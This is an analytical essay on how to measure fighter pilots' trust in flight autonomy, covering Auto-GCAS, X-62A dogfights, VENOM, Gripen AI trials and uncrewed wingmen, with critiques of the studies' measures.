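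A dogfight display that appeared only when needed would have to detect overtrust within seconds, from uncertain estimates of both chances of winning. Designers would also have to decide whether to err toward too many warnings or too few. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* cites research in which false alarms usually damaged trust less than missed problems, which is a reason to err toward too many. In a cockpit, however, every false warning also takes the pilot's eyes off the mission task.

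Another approach is to change the autonomy's behaviour. *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety system that matches how strongly it intervenes to how much attention the operator is paying. This could make a pilot's inattention less dangerous without changing the pilot's trust. It would complicate a trust test, though, because the autonomy would fly differently depending on where the pilot was looking.

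### Attention calibration in live flight

Smith and Schnell conducted live flight tests of an attention calibration system meant to help pilots divide their time between monitoring the autonomy and other tasks. Pilots did better at their non-flying tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload when they flew with the system than when they flew without it.

Better performance with less effort suggests that pilots were dividing their attention more efficiently. The increase in trust is harder to interpret. If pilots had been checking a good autonomy more than necessary, trusting it more was an improvement. But pilots who rely on a system to prompt them to look may trust the autonomy more only because that system is monitoring it. If the system missed an emergency, they might be worse off than without it.

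Smith and Schnell's abstract does not give the number of pilots or the size of the improvements, and it does not compare trust with the autonomy's performance. The most informative addition would be vignettes in which the simulated autonomy flew badly. A system that calibrated attention properly should make pilots look up more and trust the autonomy less in those vignettes.

### Transparency and handover

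Designers of displays like SoarTech's assume that pilots benefit from knowing what the software is doing. In an earlier literature review, researchers at the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory called this transparency crucial. Vogl and colleagues tested it at the same laboratory and concluded nearly the opposite.

Vogl and colleagues had 24 aviators each do four ten-minute sessions of the computer tasks. In two sessions, an extra panel showed the aviator's estimated workload and the limits at which the software would offer or impose help. In the other two, the display had only the switches that turned the automation on and off. The researchers tested each display with both forced and voluntary handovers.

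The study concluded that the panel increased workload (p = 0.002) and did not reliably affect trust (p = 0.098), while letting pilots decide on handovers increased trust (p = 0.002). It recommends leaving out such panels during demanding flying and letting pilots approve handovers except in emergencies.

The published averages do not support the conclusion about workload. Only two of the ten workload measures differed reliably between the displays, and both were better with the panel. Multitasking efficiency averaged 0.80 with the panel and 0.63 without it, and scores for responding to warning lights averaged 67 with it and 65 without. Aviators rated their workload after each session at about 61 out of 100 with either display. Unless the table's signs are reversed, the panel helped people manage several tasks at once.

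The results for situation awareness have a similar problem. Vogl and colleagues write that aviators were better at predicting what would happen next without the panel, but their prediction scores were 0.29 without it and 0.63 with it. Only their understanding of the current situation was better without it, at 0.78 compared with 0.70. Removing information from a fighter cockpit because of this study would be premature, although *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* warns that having to monitor such information continually can increase workload.

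The conclusion about handovers is more plausible, but it does not show that aviators' trust became more accurate. The automation's target score was the same in every session, 85 for the joystick task and 80 for the others, so the automation was never worse in some sessions, where trust should have fallen. On the fuel task, which aviators had watched more when handovers were forced, average scores ranged from 77 to 83 across the four arrangements. The automation was therefore about as good as the aviators already were, so there is little basis for saying that they should have watched it more or less.

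### When more trust is an improvement

Suppose a pilot could win 60% of fights by hand, from either a good or a bad starting position, and knows it. A test team tries two displays:

| | Good start | Bad start | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy's real chance of winning | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Pilot's estimate with no display | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Pilot's estimate with the first display | 85% | 70% | 77.5% |
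| Pilot's estimate with the second display | 90% | 45% | 67.5% |

The first display increases trust the most, but it makes the pilot's decisions worse. With no display, the pilot leaves the autonomy in control after a good start and takes over after a bad one. Both decisions are right. With the first display, the pilot also leaves it in control after a bad start, when flying by hand would win more often. The second display increases average trust by less than half as much, but brings both estimates close to the truth.

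Trust that falls when a system gets worse is a better sign, but the fall can have other causes. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 physicians worked with an AI whose reliability declined over four blocks of cases. Their average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03, yet only 12.5% reported noticing the decline. Half the physicians made their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's, and their confidence in those diagnoses also fell, although the diagnoses were no less accurate. Some of the lost trust may therefore have been a general loss of confidence.

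A dogfight test that already asks pilots to estimate both chances of winning could help distinguish a general loss of confidence from a response to the autonomy's flying. If the autonomy flies worse and both estimates fall together, the pilot may be losing confidence in everything. If only the estimate for the autonomy falls, and by about as much as its real chance of winning has fallen, the pilot has probably noticed that the autonomy is flying worse.

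## Using the measures in operational aircraft

Pilots in an ordinary squadron do not fly matched vignettes or rate their trust every few minutes. Their aircraft can still log who had control and when that changed, but squadron policy, automatic safety systems and the day's orders all affect who has control, so some entries may be unrelated to the pilot's opinion of the software.

### Ground collision avoidance

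The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on US Air Force F-16s takes control from the pilot, the reverse of the usual takeover. It protects pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground, for example because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness under g-forces. When it detects an imminent collision, it levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g and returns control. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out that earlier systems mostly gave warnings, which were prone to false alarms and useless to an unconscious pilot.

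Pilots were slow to accept the system. According to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a US Air Force briefing that Australian air safety investigators put online, development began in 1983 or earlier and the system "met fierce resistance" from pilots despite its potential to save their lives. They worried most about the nuisance fly-up, in which the aircraft pulls up although the pilot has the situation under control. This could ruin an attack. The designers therefore put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding the ground third.

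To measure what pilots would accept, testers then had them fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull out when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots' anxiety ratings showed whether they had pulled out earlier or later than they intended. Earlier work had expressed the comfort limit as a height above the ground, but this team used time. The resulting "nuisance budget" is the window in which Auto-GCAS has to act. It runs from the moment when a recovery no longer seems premature to the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would clear the ground.

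The same method could make takeovers from a combat autonomy easier to interpret. Suppose a pilot flying by hand pulls out of a dive 2 seconds before the last safe moment. In identical dives, the pilot takes over from a colleague 3 seconds before that moment and from the autonomy 4 seconds before it. The extra second with the colleague probably covers the time needed to judge someone else's flying and grip the stick. The further second with the autonomy suggests that the pilot is less willing to wait for software than for a person. A count of takeovers would not show this difference, because it would record one from each.

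For Auto-GCAS, the closest equivalents to a takeover are overriding a fly-up and switching the system off. Lyons and colleagues considered pilots' trust critical because pilots could turn the system off during operations. The share of flight hours with the system off is a simple measure. However, a squadron may order every pilot to switch it off for certain flights, and those hours are little evidence of any one pilot's trust.

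Overrides are more specific to the individual pilot but harder to judge. A pilot who cancels a fly-up and clears the ground comfortably was probably right that it was a nuisance. If the pilot lets the fly-up continue, engineers can calculate whether the aircraft would have hit the ground on its existing path, but not whether the pilot was about to pull up anyway. Confirming that the system saved an aircraft therefore depends partly on the pilot's account.

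### How F-16 pilots came to trust it

From 2015 to 2018, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots about Auto-GCAS. Its sample was about 500 pilots over the three years. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarised the results:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey responses | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Interviews | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
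| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and its early errors made them uncertain. Some units flew with it off, and others turned it off for formation flights. Good and bad stories about it circulated. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, written as the study began, credits the system with saving its first F-16 from hitting the ground in Syria. Lyons says an early save strongly boosted trust. The Air Force had confirmed four saves by May 2017, when it cleared the ASASI briefing for release.

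Pilots' trust shifted decisively in the second year, when the system saved a student pilot and a video of the save spread through the community. By the third year the video was, in Lyons's words, "kind of legendary", and a save involving a student and an instructor had removed most of the remaining doubt.

Lyons does not define the activation rate, but he links it to pilots' growing direct experience, so it is probably the share of pilots who had experienced a fly-up. If so, about two-thirds of the pilots in the last year had never felt the system take control, yet all of them trusted it. They must have relied on training, other pilots' stories and the video. A log of overrides would have been empty for these pilots, whether or not they trusted the system at the time. When automation acts this rarely, questionnaires and interviews can show changes in trust that don't appear in cockpit behaviour.

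The study cannot show how much the saves contributed. AFRL gave its findings to the engineers, who improved the system during the study, and Auto-GCAS became part of the pilots' training. Survey responses fell by almost half, so the pilots who answered in the third year may have been more enthusiastic than those who had stopped answering. Even so, the pilots interviewed gave a consistent account of what changed their minds, which a rising score alone would not explain.

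Complaints and trust also rose together in the second year, when pilots grew more concerned about a new kind of nuisance. By the third year they understood the problem, could predict it and knew that a fix was coming. A squadron could therefore see more overrides while its pilots are coming to trust the system more.

Pilots can also hand control over voluntarily. The F-16 has a related function, the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which lets a disoriented pilot trigger an automatic recovery. Instructors had pilots use it in training, which made the manoeuvre familiar but showed only that the pilots followed instructions. Some later chose to use it in operations, which is better evidence of trust.

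High trust in a safety system can lead pilots to take more risks. Lyons and colleagues had interviewed 15 test pilots, who liked the two chevrons on the head-up display that move together as a fly-up approaches. But the article warned that pilots might use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground than before. By the third year of the later study, pilots were using them when strafing (diving at a ground target to fire the gun). Lyons lists this among the signs of acceptance. The chevrons could make strafing safer by warning pilots when to stop, or encourage them to continue an attack for longer. Comparing the lowest point of strafing runs before and after pilots began using the chevrons would help show which happened, but counting the pilots who leave Auto-GCAS on would not.

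### The X-62A's record without takeovers

In the X-62A dogfights, the software flew and the pilots could take control. Kohler's (2024) official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives a total of 21 test flights, during which the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. However, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the 21 flights came before the dogfights. The article draws on a briefing by Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE at the time.

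Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*, counted about two dozen similar flights between the first dogfight in September 2023 and May 2024, which brings the total by then to at most about 45. None of these accounts gives the number of separate engagements, so the takeover rate remains unknown.

The safety pilots left the AI in control throughout the dogfights, and Hefron said they never had to take control during the earlier flights either. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat. According to the Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, neither he nor the safety pilot behind him touched the controls during the flight.

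But control could pass from the AI to the pilot without anyone taking it. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the X-62A approaches one, the system disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot and one of the safety pilots, called the experience "disconcerting", because the aircraft still seems to be in trouble for a moment before it recovers.

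Pilots also ended an AI agent's control for ordinary reasons. During the earlier flights, the two pilots aboard switched between agents to compare their performance. Hefron's statement could be true however many of these switches or safety trips occurred, because neither required a pilot to rescue the aircraft from the AI. The Air Force has not published how often either happened.

Safety trips make takeovers rarer regardless of what pilots think of the AI. If a trip occurs at 5,000 feet in a steep dive and the safety pilot would have taken over at 4,000 feet, the pilot never has to decide whether to take over. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a plan for flying a neural network on the X-62A or a Learjet with another automatic layer. Software can switch from the network to a safer controller, the safety trips act as a second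 switch, and the safety pilot is "the last line of safety". A pilot in that position takes over only if neither automatic system has solved the problem.

The safety pilots may therefore have trusted the trips more than the AI. Gray called the AI agents "completely unproven robots" but said that every flight test was low risk, meaning no more dangerous than flying an F-16 normally. AFRL credits the trip system with letting the team change an agent and fly it again within hours. Trust, as Lee and See define it, requires that a person has something to lose, so pilots protected by more than 200 automatic limits had less need to trust the AI.

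The record shows that the software flew acceptably within those limits, and that experienced test pilots were willing to let it fight at close range, with the aircraft passing within 2,000 feet of each other. It is much weaker evidence of whether a squadron pilot busy with other work would let the AI fly unsupervised, because the safety pilots' job was to supervise the aircraft, and no one has published their crosscheck ratios or trust ratings from these flights.

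After an hour in the aircraft, Kendall told reporters that he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. This is a self-report from an official who had come partly to express public confidence in the technology, and who had seen it fly well. His remark is a poor measure of how a pilot would behave if the AI flew badly.

Some newer protection has no switch to count at all. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a week of X-62A flights with software that blends a human pilot's commands with those of a backup controller when the aircraft nears a limit. It completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. The pilot keeps flying throughout, so the log shows no change of control. Testers could instead add up the difference between what the pilot commands and what the aircraft receives:

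total correction = ∫ |*commanded* − *delivered*| d*t*

If the pilot asks for 6 g and the software allows 4.5 g for 2 seconds, the total correction is 3 g-seconds. The same framework could in principle correct an AI's commands. The total correction might then be large even in a fight with no takeovers, and a pilot who left the controls alone would be showing trust in the AI and the software together rather than in the AI alone.

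### From one test aircraft to a fleet

In 2026 the Air Force began flying AI in ordinary F-16s. Its VENOM programme adds equipment that lets an AI agent use the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) reports that the modified aircraft started check flights in June and that an agent first controlled one in July. DARPA (2026) says that the pilot changes between human and AI control with a switch.

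Javorsek argued for measuring hours per disengagement, and a fleet of aircraft with a switch for changing control offers much of what he wanted. Several aircraft can accumulate flight hours with the same equipment, and each change of control has an exact time. But test cards will probably require many of these changes, for instance when a pilot sets up the next engagement. The log should record whether each change was planned, because otherwise frequent planned changes will look like a lack of trust.

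Gaze is less useful in these early flights because the pilots are there to monitor the AI, so a high crosscheck ratio would show only that they were doing their job. One aim of Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the programme that will use the VENOM fleet, is for pilots to direct other aircraft as well. VENOM flights could then provide evidence about divided attention. AIR's new manager is Patrick Highland, whose L-29 study tested the crosscheck ratio in live flight.

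AIR concentrates on combat beyond visual range, in which opponents are too far away for pilots to see. Testing of the X-62A has also moved toward this kind of combat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, which ended in April 2026. The AI used an infrared sensor to lock onto the target, a job that humans had done in the earlier dogfights. The Air Force planned to finish installing a new radar by the end of 2026 and resume more elaborate tests in early 2027.

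These changes affect both measures. A pilot can now reject the AI's choice of target while leaving it in control of the aircraft, so a team that counts only takeovers will miss some disagreements. Looking out of the window is also no longer a useful sign of monitoring when the opponent is a symbol on a display. The gaze regions have to separate that symbol and the AI's planned path from the rest of the tactical picture. These may be only centimetres apart, so an eye-tracking error too small to matter when distinguishing a screen from the sky could make this version of the ratio useless.

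Sweden's Gripen E raises similar problems. In May and June 2025, Saab and the German company Helsing made three flights with Helsing's AI agent, Centaur. By the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur was ready to fight a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range. The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the scenarios varied the two aircraft's starting distance, speed and relative direction. In some, the agent had no data from a supporting radar aircraft. Saab was testing the agent's performance, but a test of pilots' trust needs the same kind of variation.

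Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire simulated weapons. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that a safety pilot was aboard to take control if needed. The Gripen E has one seat, so the pilot whose trust a researcher might want to measure was also responsible for the flight's safety.

Researchers could also record whether the pilot follows each firing cue, how long that takes and what the pilot looks at before firing. A pilot who fires at once may trust the AI, while one who checks the radar first may want confirmation. But a pilot may also hold fire because the rules of engagement require it. As with takeovers, these records are most useful if the AI gives some poor cues.

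By November 2026, Saab had also flown its own AI agent, which controlled a Gripen E autonomously after training in simulation, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that Saab expected that such agents could enter operational testing or use within months. But Таралеж's *Изкуственият интелект поема контрола над изтребител в Швеция*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Saab had not published the number of flights, their exact dates or individual results. The flights show that the software can control the aircraft in these scenarios, but they provide no public measure of the pilots' trust.

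### Two hundred hours in an optionally piloted aircraft

The Canadian flights that Wang and colleagues reviewed were less dramatic than a dogfight, but they covered three years and every part of a journey. Tests from 2021 to 2023 included summer and winter conditions and the strongest crosswinds in which the manufacturer had demonstrated the aircraft. The review describes how trust, and the level of trust below which a pilot would intervene, seemed to change from one phase of flight to the next:

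| Phase | Trust in the software | Threshold for intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Fairly steady | Very low, with brief rises from impatience |
| Take-off | Falls if the nose suddenly drops after lift-off | Rises with speed, then falls once the aircraft is high enough to recover from a stall or engine failure |
| En route | Grows slowly as the software keeps flying well | Fairly steady, perhaps higher for pilots used to good autopilots |
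| Landing | Returns to its ground level after the aircraft leaves the runway | Rises fastest and reaches its highest level |

En route, the software always held the planned path better and gave a more comfortable ride than the test pilot. Trust gradually settled at a higher level. Wang and colleagues suspect that experience with ordinary autopilots helped the pilots trust the software from the start, but also led them to expect more of it.

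These patterns describe sample flights. Wang and colleagues do not publish takeover counts by year or plot trust across the whole campaign, so we cannot tell from the 200 hours whether pilots took over less in 2023 than in 2021. Even if the counts showed a fall, it could have come from the software flying better rather than from pilots trusting it more, because engineers were still tuning it. The differences between flight phases do show why hours per disengagement should not combine landings with cruising.

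One group of tests compared people's tolerance for the same motion under human and software control. A pilot or the software moved the controls back and forth at increasing speed to test how the aircraft responded. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the stress of the rollercoaster-like motion and the sense of control that comes from flying by hand.

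This evidence is useful because the pilots were reluctant to let the software make large movements even though they knew it was precise. A questionnaire about its precision might have recorded high trust and missed that reluctance. But people often cope better with motion they cause themselves, so the reluctance may have had little to do with trust in the software's ability. Repeating the test with another person at the controls would separate the two explanations, much as it would for pulling out of a dive.

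### Uncrewed wingmen

The Canadian aircraft could also fly under remote supervision, with controls on the ground for taking over. A fighter pilot who directs uncrewed wingmen will usually have no such controls. The US Air Force expects to field more than a thousand of these drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which will manoeuvre by themselves under the direction of crewed fighters. Mark Kelly, the former head of Air Combat Command, warned that pilots would resist them unless completely satisfied that the drones were safe and trustworthy.

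Without a stick to seize, pilots show doubt through the orders they give:

| Act | Why it might suggest distrust | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Retasking | The pilot doubts that the drone will finish its job | A more urgent target appears |
| Cancelling | The pilot thinks the drone is making a mistake | The target turns out to be friendly |
| Micromanaging | The pilot gives headings and altitudes instead of a goal | Several aircraft must arrive at an exact time |
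| Withholding work | The pilot keeps choosing other drones or does the job alone | The other drones are closer |

Micromanaging is the most distinctive of these because it can occur while the drone's mission stays the same. Researchers could measure it by counting orders per task. If one pilot orders a drone to attack a radar and then leaves it alone, while another gives the same order and then six course changes, the counts are 1 and 7. A retasking rate needs a different denominator, such as the number of tasks assigned, because a pilot with four drones has more chances to change a plan than a pilot with one.

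Neither measure should include approvals that the rules require. Kendall said that there would always be human oversight when such aircraft use weapons. A pilot who must approve every shot will do so whether or not they trust the aircraft, although a long delay before approving one might still reveal doubt.

The controls also affect how many orders a pilot gives. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* describes a test in which a battle manager in an L-39 used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s, which worked together against two mock enemy jets. Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory flew the aircraft with Lockheed Martin. The test was the third in its series and the first in which a human directed the AI in real time.

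A touchscreen is quick to install but may be hard to use while flying. Michael Atwood of the drone maker General Atomics, who had flown in a jet with a tablet, found it "really hard to fly the airplane" and think about another aircraft too. A pilot may therefore leave a drone alone because correcting it is too much trouble, and better controls could lead pilots to give more orders even if their trust stays the same. Having someone else fly, as in the L-39 test, makes it easier to see how often a person wants to intervene, but it leaves out much of a real fighter pilot's workload.

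The crosscheck ratio also needs a new definition. In ACE's tests, pilots directed drones as their mission task and monitored the dogfight. With uncrewed wingmen, a look at a drone could be mission work or monitoring. One solution is to count the look as mission work if the pilot gives that drone an order within a few seconds, and as monitoring otherwise. This is approximate, because a pilot who looks and decides that no order is necessary may have been planning the battle rather than checking the drone.

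With several drones, one overall ratio can conceal what is happening. In this invented minute of flight, a pilot supervises four drones, and one develops a fault:

| | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Time monitoring each reliable drone | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Time monitoring the faulty drone | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Time on other work | 40 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Ratio for all four drones | 0.50 | 0.67 |
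| Ratio for each reliable drone | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Ratio for the faulty drone | 0.13 | 0.42 |

The overall ratio suggests that the pilot trusts the group less, but the separate ratios show that one drone accounts for the entire increase. Checking the faulty drone left the pilot less time to check the other three, so the fall from 0.13 to 0.08 does not mean that the pilot now trusts them more. A pilot who had come to doubt all four might produce the same figures for lack of time.

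Earlier laboratory research had found a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in reliable ones beside it. Joseph Lyons of AFRL and his colleagues tested whether it would occur with experienced pilots and a more realistic task. In their simulator experiment, which PsyPost reported, 13 fighter pilots watched four drones for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one drone to strike a target on the ground.

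The pilots did not trust the reliable drones significantly less when an unreliable one flew with them. They seemed to judge each drone separately. The researchers also gave the drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, to see whether this would stop distrust from spreading between them. This made no clear difference, but distrust had spread little anyway.

With 13 pilots, a simple comparison of each person's ratings has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.85 standard deviations or larger. The study could therefore have missed a moderate pull-down effect, and Lyons called for replication. The task may also have made it easier to tell the drones apart, because looking for errors was part of the pilots' job. In a real battle, a pilot might learn only that one of the four had failed, not which one.

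The unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload, and they reported less workload when they trusted the drones more. The extra workload is a practical problem even if pilots distrust only that drone, because it leaves them less time to supervise the others.

Pilots' choice of drone for a strike could be a better test. If 13 pilots each choose one of four drones for each of four strikes, and one drone is unreliable, random choice would send that drone on about 13 of the 52 strikes. If pilots chose it much less often, that would show they acted on their doubts about it. To find out whether those doubts had spread to the reliable drones, researchers could offer another way to make the strike, such as the pilot's own weapons, and see whether pilots stopped using those drones too.
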